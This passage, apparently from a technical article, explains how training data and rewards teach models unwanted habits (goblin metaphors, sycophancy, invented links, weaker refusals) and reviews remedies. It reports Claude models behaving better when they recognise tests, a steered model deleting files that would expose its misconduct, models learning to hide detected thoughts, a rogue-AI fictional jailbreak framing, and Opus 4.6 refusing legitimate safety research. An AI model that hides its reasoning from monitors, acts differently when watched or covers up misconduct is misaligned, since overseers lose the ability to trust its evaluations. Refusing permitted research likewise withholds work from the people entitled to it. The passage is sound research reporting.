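Here d measures how much training has raised the preferred response's log-probability relative to the rejected response's, and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The correction a measures how much more the preferred response expresses the unwanted concept than the rejected response does. λ sets the strength of the correction and is 0 in ordinary DPO.

Each pair's influence on the weights is proportional to 1 − σ(βd + λa). At the start of training d is zero, so without a correction this factor is 0.5. If the preferred response contains the unwanted links and λa is 2, the factor falls to 0.12. If the rejected response contains them and λa is −2, it rises to 0.88. The model therefore learns less from a pair when the links are in the preferred response and more when they are in the rejected one.

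The four remedies cancel the concept's contribution in different places:

- Reward shaping subtracts it directly, using r′ = r − λs, where s scores the concept in a response. An SAE feature or another direction in the model's activity can supply the score.
- Steering during training adds the concept's direction to the model's activity. This already makes responses with the concept more likely, so the weights have less to learn. The developer removes the steering afterwards.
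- Inoculation prompting asks for the concept in the training prompt, for instance with an instruction to use many emojis. The instruction explains the emojis in the preferred response, and the developer leaves it out when people use the model.
- Data filtering removes pairs, or single tokens, whose preference the concept seems to explain, so the concept no longer predicts which response wins.

Prompting or steering a model towards a trait during training can prevent it from learning that trait. The formula explains why. Training changes the weights only as much as needed to account for the preferences, and a temporary prompt or steering vector already accounts for some of them.

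Reward shaping and steering can also strengthen a concept if the developer reverses the sign, whereas filtering can only stop the model from learning it. One finding therefore gives the developer several actions with the same goal, much like the lists of options that Ustun and colleagues produce for loan applicants. The developer still has to find out what else each action changes.

### Persona vectors and concept ablation

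Steering during training builds on work by Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) on persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. To compute one, a developer instructs a model to show the trait, instructs it to do the opposite, and has it answer the same questions both ways. A judge model discards answers that don't follow the instructions. The vector is the difference between the average activity in the two sets of answers:

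v = h̄₊ − h̄₋

According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers can use these vectors to monitor a model or suppress a trait after training. Chen's group also added the vector during fine-tuning and removed it afterwards, a method they call preventative steering.

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes the unwanted concept during training instead of adding it. If the columns of V are perpendicular directions of length 1 that represent the concept, the method replaces the activity h with:

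h − VVᵀh

The model then has to learn the task without using those directions.

*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan et al., 2026) compared these methods in nine experiments. In each, the training data showed one trait the model should learn and one it shouldn't. For example, one dataset gave reckless advice about extreme sports in French. Training on narrow bad advice sometimes makes models harmful in general, and the model was supposed to learn to answer in French without becoming harmful in this way. On average, preventative steering and inoculation prompting offered better trade-offs than CAFT between keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one.

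Inoculation prompting requires a starting model that can show the unwanted trait on request. In three experiments the model could not do this reliably, for instance because safety training made it refuse to write hate speech. Inoculation prompting was among the worst methods in these experiments, while preventative steering worked in two and the researchers' own method worked in all three. Their method trains a small set of additional weights to produce the unwanted trait, attaches them during the main training, and then discards them.

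Inoculation prompting can also hide a trait instead of removing it. After training with a prompt that asked for an evil assistant, the trait could return when someone told the model "You are not a malicious, evil assistant." A developer who tested only ordinary prompts would have missed this side effect. The basic version of the researchers' method created no such triggers in their tests, but it preserved less of the desired trait than inoculation prompting did. Riché and colleagues caution that their averages are uncertain.

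Persona vectors are not available for every trait. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tested 53 traits on two models. In Qwen3-8B, steering could strengthen 28 of them, the model already showed 24 strongly, and one resisted steering. In gpt-oss-20b, the counts were 18, 29 and 5. They could not compute a vector for the remaining trait, evil, in the usual way because the model refused to write the examples, but a vector from a fine-tuned version of the model still worked.

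*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) used Olmo 3's published checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. In the 7-billion-weight version, persona vectors formed within the first 0.22% of pretraining and still steered the finished model. Preference training reduced the effect of steering towards evil or sycophancy more than any other training stage. This suggests that developers can compute a trait's persona vector before preference training, and that preference training strongly influences how readily the model shows the trait.

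### Traits that the researchers planted

In ordinary preference data, nobody knows for certain what a model should have learned. Bhalla and colleagues therefore planted five traits in the data: cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence, avoiding conflict, and mentioning goblins, which refers to a real episode at OpenAI. For each trait, they rewrote about 87,000 fine-tuning responses and created 13,680 preference pairs in which the preferred response showed the trait, roughly 5% of each dataset. They had to change the fine-tuning data because preference training can hardly strengthen a behaviour that the starting model almost never shows.

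After training on the goblin data, the model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to reasoning and mathematics tests. When asked to explain sarcoidosis, a disease that often affects the lungs, to a five-year-old, it described tiny goblins making clumps in a pillow. With reward shaping, it described clumps of cells instead. The four remedies generally reduced the planted traits substantially, but filtering single tokens was less reliable for traits such as formality, which are spread over a whole response.

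The planted traits show that the remedies can work, but they were easy cases. The researchers wrote pairs that differed mainly in the trait, and wrote further examples to compute the trait's direction. On 200 test prompts, the goblin direction perfectly separated responses with goblins from those without. Goodfire reports that the method for reading the data also identified the goblins, but a word that rarely belongs in an answer is easier to find than a subtle change in tone.

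Formatting habits were a harder test, because a model trained on Dolci picks up several at once. The researchers aimed each remedy at one habit at a time, such as bold text, emojis or tables, and counted how often the trained model used each of the five habits they studied. Token filtering and reward shaping worked best overall, usually with little loss of accuracy. But most versions of the remedies also reduced other habits. This may suit a developer who wants plainer answers, but not one who wants to reduce emojis while keeping tables.

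Acting on SAE features caused fewer of these side effects but removed less of the targeted habit. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that an SAE splits bold text across several features, such as one for web formatting and another for scientific documents, so acting on one leaves the others in place. A broader direction has the opposite problem because it captures formatting in general.

### Refusals lost to fictional framings

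The analysis predicted that training on Dolci would make models more willing to answer harmful requests. Goodfire traced part of this effect to pairs that present such a request as fiction. In one pair, the prompt tells the model to play a rogue AI in a world without ethics and find a dealer who can deliver a substance discreetly. The preferred response goes along with the story, and the rejected one refuses.

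The prediction was correct for all the models tested on Dolci, and a 70-billion-parameter model trained on Ai2's older Tulu 3 data showed the same effect. This is consistent with the finding by Moskvoretskii and colleagues that preference training weakens steering towards an evil persona, because a model can be harder to steer that way and still be more willing to help someone who claims to be writing a novel.

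The table shows the best result for each remedy in two of the models. Harmful responses are averaged over several safety tests, and accuracy over 17 reasoning tasks.

| Model | Training | Harmful responses | Harmless requests answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | Before preference training | 15.7% | 88.8% | 40.4% |
| | Ordinary DPO | 21.7% | 98.8% | 43.4% |
| | With 5% of pairs removed | 15.6% | 96.0% | 42.9% |
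| | With steering | 5.9% | 82.0% | 42.8% |
| | With reward shaping | 4.0% | 84.4% | 42.5% |
| Olmo 3.1, 32 billion weights | Before preference training | 9.0% | 90.0% | 58.8% |
| | Ordinary DPO | 14.3% | 100.0% | 69.8% |
| | With 5% of pairs removed | 5.1% | 97.6% | 68.8% |
| | With steering | 11.6% | 99.6% | 70.1% |
| | With reward shaping | 3.4% | 96.4% | 68.9% |

Reward shaping produced the fewest harmful responses in both models, but whether a developer should choose it depends on the side effects they can accept. Suppose they will accept a drop of at most five percentage points, compared with ordinary DPO, in the share of harmless requests the model answers. For Llama, only filtering stays within this limit, and it leaves harmful responses at 15.6%. For Olmo, all three remedies stay within it, so reward shaping is the best choice. A developer with this limit would therefore respond to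 the same finding about the dataset with a different remedy for each model.

Accuracy and safety both improved compared with the models before preference training, and Goodfire describes the result as an improvement in both safety and performance. But Llama with reward shaping answered fewer harmless requests than before preference training, and the share answered by the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 fell from 89.6% to 80.4%. A weaker correction might avoid some of this loss, since its strength determines the balance between refusals and usefulness.

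To compare the remedies, the researchers planned 19 training runs for each of the two smaller models: 12 combinations of settings for steering, 4 for reward shaping and 3 for filtering. At about $80 a run, the earlier estimate for a 7-billion-weight model, the runs would cost roughly $1,500 per model, which most developers can afford. However, choosing the best setting for each remedy favours steering over filtering, because steering gets 12 attempts and filtering gets only 3.

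Inoculation prompting often failed to improve refusals, so the researchers left it out of these results. Steering, in its original form, pushed the model's activity away from refusal while it trained on preferred responses, so that the weights would have to learn to refuse more strongly. But the trained models responded less to the refusal direction, even when the researchers recomputed it, so the training had partly damaged a tool that a developer might want to use later.

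Steering towards refusal on the rejected responses worked better. Many of these responses were refusals, and steering reduced how much the model learned from their rejection. In the 70-billion-weight model, harmful responses fell from 19.7% to 8.8%, compared with 17.9% for the original form, and the model still answered 98.8% of harmless requests. Reward shaping reduced harmful responses to 0.3%, but the model then answered only 85.6% of harmless requests.

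### Correct predictions without an effective remedy

The search by prompt found narrower behaviours, which the remedies changed much less. Each row of the table covers 100 test prompts given to the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and lower numbers are better.

| Behaviour | Before DPO | Ordinary DPO | Best remedy | Share of increase undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented links | 37 | 412 | 354, filtering | 15% |
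| Praise for nonsense physics, from 1 to 7 | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80, reward shaping | 44% |
| Features of an unwanted kind of fan fiction, average score | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83, filtering | 7% |
| Benchmarks recognised | 8% | 25% | 23%, reward shaping | 12% |

The last column is calculated from the other three. Only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant.

The trained model gave more links when people asked for resources on sensitive subjects, such as prejudice in healthcare. Preferred responses in the data gave web addresses for reports and articles, while rejected ones named organisations or described where to look. The model copied the appearance of well-sourced answers, but most of its additional links led nowhere. After training on data with 9,732 pairs removed (3.75% of the total) because the preferred response contained links, the model still invented 354 links. Unless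 the filter missed many links, the remaining pairs must also have encouraged the model to invent them, perhaps by favouring answers that look thorough. Reward shaping resulted in between 399 and 429 invented links, so some settings were slightly worse than no intervention.

The flattery in physics would have been easy to miss because preference training made little difference on 15 general tests of sycophancy. Dolci contains physics questions for which the preferred answer starts by praising the person who asked. When the researchers sent the trained model physics prompts with fake equations, it praised them more than it had before preference training. The strongest reward shaping removed just under half of the increase. In a separate attempt to reduce general sycophancy, stronger shaping did little more than return the model's sycophancy to its earlier level, and eventually lowered its accuracy.

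The researchers found a possible cause of the fan fiction outside the preference data. The stories belong to a narrow genre in which characters break wind in a pond and the fish die. Removing the relevant cluster of preference pairs, 0.3% of the data, slightly increased the score, to 3.91. The researchers then found many more such stories in the fine-tuning data, which the model had learned from earlier. Other pairs that rewarded writing fan fiction could therefore have strengthened the behaviour. A thorough fix would be to clean the fine-tuning data and repeat both training stages.

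Removing the pairs that seemed to teach the model about benchmarks, the standard tests of its abilities, also failed to make it recognise them less often. It named the correct benchmark for 28% of descriptions, compared with 25% after ordinary DPO. This matters because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

Bhalla and colleagues attribute these failures to concepts that are not independent. Praise for a physics question combines physics, politeness and agreement, most of which a developer wants to keep. The data may also contain too few clear examples of the behaviour on its own. Their experiments with wanted traits support this explanation. Rewarding playfulness across the whole dataset made a model much more playful, but at the highest setting its average accuracy fell by 10.7 points and it lost nearly all its ability to solve logic puzzles.

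Rewarding a poetic style only on about 6,400 creative-writing pairs largely avoided this side effect. A judge model rated the resulting stories and poems as better, and the model's average accuracy stayed within one point of the original at every setting. Restricting a change to the relevant data can therefore limit its side effects, but the developer needs data in which the trait is easy to isolate.

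### Access as a limit on action

These actions require more than a finished model. According to Ai2 (2026), Goodfire needed the individual preference pairs, checkpoints from intermediate stages, the training recipes, and tests that could show what changed. Ai2 publishes all of these for Olmo 3, so the researchers could change one part of the process, rerun the training, and compare the result with the official model.

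With less access, a developer has fewer options:

| What the developer has | Which changes are possible |
|---|---|
| Use of the model through a company's service | Changing prompts; sometimes fine-tuning on new examples |
| The finished weights | Steering, editing weights and further training on new data |
| The preference pairs and the model from before preference training | All four remedies during preference training |
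| The fine-tuning data and an earlier checkpoint as well | Removing the cause of a behaviour, such as the fan fiction, from the fine-tuning data |

In recourse terms, a developer's feasible actions depend on what they can access. A developer who downloads only the finished weights might learn from Goodfire's analysis that certain preference pairs weakened the model's refusals, but could not retrain the model without those pairs. They could add new examples of refusals, but that is a different action with its own side effects. Companies that keep their data private can use the method internally, but outsiders cannot check the findings or try a different fix.

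Goodfire and Ai2 both benefit from a favourable account of the study, because Goodfire is building the method into Silico, a product for developers who train models, and Ai2 promotes open models. Still, Goodfire acknowledges that it could only partly correct the invented links and the flattery, and its first priority is to fix more of the problems it finds. It plans to rewrite the examples that cause them and use the same analysis to predict what the new versions would teach. Developers could then fix a mostly useful pair instead of deleting it, if they are allowed to change the data and retrain the model.

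## How OpenAI traced goblins in its models' answers to a reward

OpenAI can inspect and change every stage of its own models' training, but it took months to find out why ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company found the cause. The models had started putting small creatures into metaphors, such as calling a troublesome file format a "file-format goblin". This did little harm, but by the time OpenAI could explain it, the next model was already in training.

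### From a rising count to one personality

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, so the company checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming. It found the first link to the cause only after GPT-5.4, when staff and users noticed a bigger increase.

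The link was a setting that let users choose ChatGPT's personality. One option, "Nerdy", told the model to be a playful mentor and to undercut pretension through "playful use of language". It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Compared with all other responses, the number of mentions per response was:

(66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 26.7 ÷ 0.34 ≈ 78 times as high

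OpenAI reasoned that a general fashion on the internet would have spread more evenly. But the ratio alone does not show that training was responsible, because the personality's instructions asked for whimsy and people who choose a nerdy assistant may ask more about games and fantasy. These factors explain the growth between models less well. PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* reports, from OpenAI's figures, that goblin mentions under Nerdy rose by 3,881% between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, or about 40-fold. Unless the instructions or the users changed greatly in that time, something in training must have contributed.

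### The reward that favoured creatures

OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers produced during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, it tended to give higher scores to the answers with either word.

Because both answers were to the same task, the difference can't come from users asking about fantasy games, and it is also unlikely to be chance. OpenAI does not give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that produces 76.2% is 21, with 16 in favour of the creatures. If the words had no effect on the reward and the datasets were independent, 16 or more of 21 would favour the creatures about 1.3% of the time. A search through many rewards could still turn up such a result by chance, but that is less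 likely here because this reward belonged to the personality in which the goblins were concentrated.

The comparison does not show whether the reward favoured the creatures themselves or something else in those answers. Answers with goblins may be more playful throughout, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. To find out, a developer could replace "goblin" with a plain word, leave the rest of the answer unchanged, and score it again. If the score hardly fell, a model trained on the same reward without goblins might develop another verbal habit. OpenAI does not report such a test, or how much higher the answers with creatures scored.

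The reward also can't explain where the first goblins came from, since training can only reinforce words that the model already writes. A commenter on *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a forum post written shortly before OpenAI's account, points out that programmers have long filled their writing with such creatures. An early UNIX manual describes a gnome who collects the characters people type. One guess is that models picked up the habit from text like this in pretraining.

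### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied the reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. It then tracked mentions of goblins and gremlins during training, with and without those instructions, and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. This is compatible with the clustering of mentions under Nerdy. If a model starts with 78 mentions per 10,000 answers under Nerdy and 1 elsewhere, doubling both gives 156 and 2, which is still 78 to 1.

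The formula that Bhalla and colleagues used to plan their remedies does not predict this spread. It multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r/β), separately for every prompt. Without the Nerdy instructions, the reward r contains no bonus for goblins, so a developer who relied on the formula would have expected goblins to become more common only with those instructions. But the model uses the same weights for all prompts, so an adjustment made for one prompt can change the answers to others.

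In actual use, the habit spread less evenly across personalities. According to PC Gamer, mentions of goblins rose by 737% under the "Quirky" personality and 265% under "Friendly" between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but fell under "Efficient" and "Professional". The instructions for the last two may have suppressed the habit even though the model had learned it.

OpenAI describes a second route, in which some answers written during reinforcement learning became examples for supervised fine-tuning. A habit strengthened by the reward could therefore enter the data for later training. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, it found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Looking further, it also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons used in the same way, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

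A simplified calculation shows how this loop works. Let o be the odds that an answer mentions a goblin, k the factor by which the reward multiplies those odds in each generation of models, and f the share of goblin examples that developers filter out before reusing the answers. If the next model starts with the odds in its fine-tuning data, then approximately:

o_next = (1 − f) × k × o

With k = 2 and no filtering, the odds are eight times as high after three generations. Removing the reward sets k to 1, which stops the growth but leaves the goblins already in the data. Filtering alone has to catch half of the goblin examples just to keep the odds steady. These numbers are invented, and real fine-tuning data has other sources too, but a developer has good reason to both remove the reward and filter the data.

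OpenAI's evidence for the spread is that the two rates rose together and that the words appeared in the reused data. A stronger test would train copies of one checkpoint with and without the reward, and with and without the reused answers, then count the mentions of goblins in each copy's answers. OpenAI reports no such experiment. It could act on weaker evidence because it was retiring the personality and no longer needed a reward for it, so removing the reward had little downside.

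### Three models at different stages

The actions open to OpenAI depended on how far each model had got when it found the cause.

| Model | Stage when OpenAI found the cause | Main action | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | In use | Retire the Nerdy personality | Mentions fell |
| GPT-5.5 | Training had begun | Add an instruction to the prompt in Codex | ChatGPT still produced goblins in May |
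| Later models | Training had not begun | Remove the reward and filter the data | No published count |

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026 and attributes a drop in GPT-5.4's goblin mentions to that change. If Nerdy's users switched to other personalities and saw goblins mentioned at the usual rate there, total mentions would have fallen by about 66% (1 − 0.333/0.975). But users lost a personality that some of them presumably liked, and the tendency remained in the model's weights.

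GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality in ChatGPT, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. A commenter on the forum post had asked GPT-5.5 for a wry sense of humour. After they told it that they liked its goblins, it mentioned goblins in every other reply.

OpenAI employees noticed GPT-5.5's habit of mentioning goblins as soon as they tested it in Codex, and the company added an instruction to the prompt. The instruction forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the request, and it appears twice in a prompt of more than 3,500 words. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction in full and calls it a workaround. OpenAI also published a command that lets users remove the instruction if they want the goblin references.

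A developer who changes one stage of training must repeat that stage and everything after it. Deleting a reward takes almost no effort before reinforcement learning begins, but once that stage is finished, it requires another training run and delays the release. Developers therefore have fewer feasible fixes as training proceeds, or at least the easiest fixes become harder. OpenAI does not say whether it considered retraining GPT-5.5. Adding a line to the prompt was a reasonable choice for such a harmless habit, but retraining might have been worth the delay if the reward had taught the model to give dangerous advice.

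OpenAI had its first figures in November. If it had traced them to the reward then, it might have been able to remove the reward before GPT-5.5's training began. Investigating sooner can therefore give developers more feasible options, although they can't investigate every odd word equally thoroughly. OpenAI reports that this investigation produced new tools for auditing models' behaviour, which could shorten the next investigation.

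Removing the reward and filtering the data help only models trained afterwards. A developer can accept a fix that works only in a later model, whereas a refused loan applicant gains nothing from advice that helps only the next applicant. But the developer then has to assume that an explanation found in one model still applies to another trained with different data and rewards.

### What outsiders could learn from the answers

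"Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later" shows how hard it was to find the cause without OpenAI's records. Arena, a website where people compare models' answers, had already confirmed the habit from its own traffic. The post quotes Arena as saying that it used no instruction against gremlins. The post's author then spent about an hour testing five models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, mostly with ten answers per prompt.

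When asked for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time, while GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" half the time. When asked about fantasy and adventure, the five models mentioned goblins twice in 50 answers, both times in answers from older models. The author took this as evidence against the theory that training on human preferences or similar rewards caused the habit, and leaned slightly towards thinking that coding personas sometimes bring it out.

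The goblins appeared in metaphors, and one-word answers leave no room for those. Ten answers are also too few to detect an uncommon habit. If one answer in a hundred contained a goblin, a sample of ten would contain none about 90% of the time. Even a larger test of this kind could have measured only how often the words appeared, and identifying the reward required its scores.

The same tests suggest that the Codex prompt may have side effects. When asked whether goblins were good or bad, GPT-5.5 answered "bad" all ten times without a system prompt and "good" all ten times with the Codex prompt. GPT-5.4 never named a goblin as its creature without the prompt, but did so three times out of ten with it, even though the question told the model to ignore its system prompt. The samples are small, and any of the prompt's other instructions could be responsible, but developers shouldn't assume that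 a prompt changes only what it mentions.

### What the model's internals could have added

OpenAI's published explanation uses word counts, reward scores and a search of the training data, with no analysis of the model's internal activity. It is especially useful to developers because it identifies a reward, which they control directly. Finding a feature for goblins inside GPT-5.4 would have shown how the model represents them, but developers would still have had to find out which part of training strengthened that feature.

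Internal analysis could have helped show how much of the nerdy personality had spread to ordinary answers. A developer could compute a direction in the model's activations for the nerdy style, as researchers do for persona vectors, and measure whether activations on ordinary answers moved along it during training. If they did, the model had picked up more of the personality than its vocabulary, and filtering out creature words would leave the rest in place. If only creature-related activity increased, the filter might be enough.

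It could also have made the filter more precise. OpenAI filtered out training data that contained creature words, but a word list also matches a question about feeding pigeons. A feature that responds to whimsical creatures in metaphors, if a developer could find one, would not match such questions. A single direction easily separated the goblins that Bhalla and colleagues planted in their data, although raccoons and pigeons might be harder to separate.

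With a direction for GPT-5.5, OpenAI could have steered the model instead of using the prompt. Steering could have avoided a long list of forbidden animals, but it would have needed its own tests for side effects, and prompting was simpler. OpenAI did not need any of this analysis to decide to remove the reward. By Orgad and colleagues' definition, an internal finding would have been actionable here only if it had led OpenAI to do something else, such as removing other traces of the personality.

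### Whether the repair lasted

ChatGPT was still mentioning goblins in early May. TidBITS's *ChatGPT’s Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI’s Fixes* (2026) describes a discussion about a presentation in which ChatGPT began to write sentences such as "The spreadsheet goblin is still a goblin." The article's author added a request for no goblins to their own instructions. The continued mentions do not show that the training repairs failed. OpenAI had added its instruction to Codex, and GPT-5.5 had started training too early to benefit fully from the other changes.

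PC Gamer calls the instruction a "band aid solution" and suspects that OpenAI has not addressed the root cause. That is fair for GPT-5.5, but for later models, removing the reward does address the cause OpenAI identified. A more serious objection is that removing it deals with only one reward among many. OpenAI noticed this habit because "goblin" is a strange word and easy to count. A reward that made models slightly more likely to agree with users would be harder to notice, and reused answers could spread that tendency in the same way.

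Later models should provide a better test. According to OpenAI's safety document *GPT-5.6* (2026), GPT-5.6 models replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT from August 6, more than three months after OpenAI explained the goblins. OpenAI does not seem to have published a goblin count for GPT-5.6 or its successors. Fewer complaints would be weak evidence that the habit is gone, because a prompt can hide a habit that remains in the weights. OpenAI could check by removing any instruction against mentioning creatures and counting how often they appear in the new models' answers, with and without the old Nerdy prompt.

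## Claude's awareness of being tested, and the fixes Anthropic ruled out

OpenAI can check whether a model has stopped mentioning goblins by counting the mentions. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that a prompt is part of a test, is harder to check because it can change the test results. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will pass and may still do harm in ordinary use. When the outside organisation Apollo Research tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it found low rates of deception but could not rule out that evaluation awareness was partly responsible (Fortune, 2025).

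### Features that grew during training

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a document on the model's abilities and risks, describes a study of the model's internals before release. As training went on, the model wrote more often that it was being tested, and Anthropic wanted to know whether it also recognised tests without mentioning them.

The researchers trained an SAE on activity from the model's middle layer, then looked for features that were more active in the final model than at an early checkpoint. They used several sets of honeypots, scenarios that appear to give a model a chance to do something seriously wrong. On one set, the feature whose activity grew most responded to fake or suspicious content. The researchers measured activity only on the prompts for that set, so the growth could not come from the model's own remarks about testing. Features for machine-generated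 text, fiction and discussions of AI safety were also among the ten that grew most on at least one set. The features' activity hardly changed on ordinary pretraining text.

A second comparison used the models' outputs. For each possible next token, a model computes a score z, and higher scores mean higher probabilities. The researchers exaggerated the difference between Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5:

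z_amplified = z_new + α (z_new − z_old)

The amplified model is the same as Sonnet 4.5 at α = 0. At α = 1, it mentioned more often that it was being tested, and often did so earlier in its answer.

### What happened when Anthropic suppressed the features

To test whether this recognition affected behaviour, Anthropic steered the model away from 14 directions. Ten were SAE features. The other four were differences in activity between paired prompts, such as a prompt introducing a fictional scenario and a prompt introducing a real one.

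On 100 honeypot prompts, the unsteered model mentioned being tested more than 80% of the time and never took a harmful action. Suppressing any of the 14 directions made it mention tests much less often. Suppressing some of them also led to harmful actions, on at most 8 to 9% of the prompts. In one scenario, the steered model deleted files that would have exposed its misconduct. The unsteered model had refused to delete them and had not mentioned a test, so it may have refused partly because it recognised the test without saying so.

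Any strong change to a model's internal activity might make it behave worse, so Anthropic also suppressed ten random SAE features at the same strength. This led to no harmful actions. If the researchers tested each feature on all 100 prompts, there were none in 1,000 attempts, which would put the average rate below roughly 0.3%. This is good evidence that the effect depends on what the features represent. The control is less informative for the four paired-prompt directions, which had different strengths. Anthropic also could not rule out that some directions mix recognition of tests with ethical behaviour.

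The effect was moderate and varied between tests. Harmful actions rose from zero to a few percent in scenarios about sabotaging research and stayed at zero in those about financial crime. Even the worst honeypot result was below Sonnet 4's roughly 11%, so much of Sonnet 4.5's improvement appears to be real. Anthropic found no sign that the model was trying to fool its testers, and suspects that recognising a test simply makes the model's ethical principles more salient. Tests would still underestimate how often the model does harm when it thinks a situation is real.

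### What Anthropic removed from the training of Opus 4.5

A developer could try to reduce evaluation awareness by penalising the model for mentioning tests, which would take only some preference pairs or an extra reward term. They could also penalise activity along the directions that Anthropic had found. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reports that the company instead removed training environments and data that it suspected of making the problem worse. It did not add data to counter evaluation awareness or directly discourage it in any other way.

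Sonnet 4.5's training included scenarios very similar to some of the honeypots used to test it, which may have taught the model to recognise them as well as to behave well in them. Opus 4.5 was not trained on such scenarios. Its ethical training instead included requests from users who could solve a problem in a convenient but unethical way.

At first this seemed to work. The UK AI Security Institute found that an early checkpoint of Opus 4.5 mentioned tests less often than Sonnet 4.5 did. But the rate rose as training continued and ended near Sonnet 4.5's level. Anthropic could not fully determine why. Its best guess is that the rise came from other training that taught Opus 4.5 to think about the motives behind users' requests, since one possible motive for a suspicious request is to test the model.

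If this is correct, the remaining cause is something Anthropic wants to keep. A model that reasoned less about why people ask for things would probably also be worse at recognising misuse. Removing this training might reduce the unwanted behaviour but exceed the limit on lost abilities in the developer's optimisation problem.

Anthropic then repeated the steering experiments. In automated audits, where another model runs scenarios designed to bring out bad behaviour, suppressing evaluation awareness modestly increased misaligned behaviour. Suppressing random features had a similar but weaker effect, so steering itself probably caused part of the increase. Two sets of honeypots showed no change. In a third, about blackmail, some of the test-related directions slightly increased harmful actions, but random features did not. In tests of deception and sycophancy, some directions made the model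 behave better, and random features sometimes had effects of similar size.

Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness had a noticeably weaker effect on Opus 4.5 than on Sonnet 4.5, though it acknowledges that it used somewhat different directions and tests for the two models. The comparison also does not show that removing the data caused the difference. To test that, a developer would need a second Opus 4.5 trained with the suspected data left in, and Anthropic reports no such model.

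### Why a developer would rule out the cheapest fix

Anthropic does not explain in that passage why it chose not to train against evaluation awareness. The forum post *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* gives the usual argument against such training, which it calls the "Most Forbidden Technique". If a developer penalises unwanted thoughts detected in a model's reasoning or internal activity, the model can learn to have the same thoughts in a form that the detector misses.

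Suppose a model recognises 60 of 100 tests and mentions this in 48 answers. A developer can set those 48 aside and judge the model on the other 52, of which 12 are unreliable because the model recognised the test without saying so. If the developer then penalises mentions of testing until they disappear, the penalty is equally low whether the model has stopped recognising tests or only stopped mentioning them. Counting mentions can't distinguish the two cases either, because the count is zero in both. In the second case, all 100 answers look usable but 60 are unreliable.

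Penalising evaluation awareness would game the evaluation rather than improve the model, and the developer would lose a measurement they need for later decisions. A cost function for a single repair omits this loss. Anthropic could have applied this penalty but chose to exclude it from its feasible set.

What a model says about tests and what it can recognise do sometimes move in opposite directions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes these results from the UK institute, which tested an early checkpoint of that model:

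| Measure | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions being tested | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Identifies which of two conversations is a test | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognises a single conversation as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

A developer who looked only at the first row would conclude that the problem had nearly gone.

Anthropic also looked for unspoken recognition of testing with an activation oracle, a copy of the model fine-tuned to describe internal activity in words. On the blackmail test, steering almost eliminated mentions of testing, but the oracle's descriptions still contained signs of recognition for a fairly high share of answers. That share may be an overestimate, because the researchers checked 50 tokens per answer and counted an answer if the description of any one token suggested a test. If the oracle wrongly flagged 2% of tokens, independently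 of one another, it would flag 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%, of answers with no recognition.

Anthropic similarly tries not to let rewards depend on the text in which Claude reasons before it answers, but this is hard to guarantee. During the training of Opus 4.6, a technical error let this text affect the reward in fewer than 0.01% of episodes, mostly late ones.

Removing data is not completely safe either. A developer who tried many datasets and kept the one that left the features least active would also be selecting for awareness that those features don't detect. But a few such choices put much less optimization pressure on the measurement than thousands of training steps that each use it as a signal.

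Developers can also make the tests more realistic instead of changing the model. When the researchers asked Opus 4.6 to write software that disguises test prompts, it refused, partly because the software would undermine safety evaluations. Features for harmful and deceptive requests were already active on the prompt, so the model seems to have mistaken the research for misuse. Opus 4.6 refused 14% of a set of reasonable safety research tasks, down from around 60% for the Claude 4.5 models.

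### The case for training on internal signals

Some researchers think that developers can train on internal signals if they are careful. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used them to reduce false claims by Gemma 3, an open model with 12 billion weights. They trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on labels from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web. Two probes find claims in an answer and estimate whether each is false. The system then asks the model to keep, retract or correct each suspicious claim, and another probe scores its response. The reward is:

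R = legibility × relevance × p

Here p is the probe's estimated probability that the response handled the error properly. The original model evaluates the other two factors.

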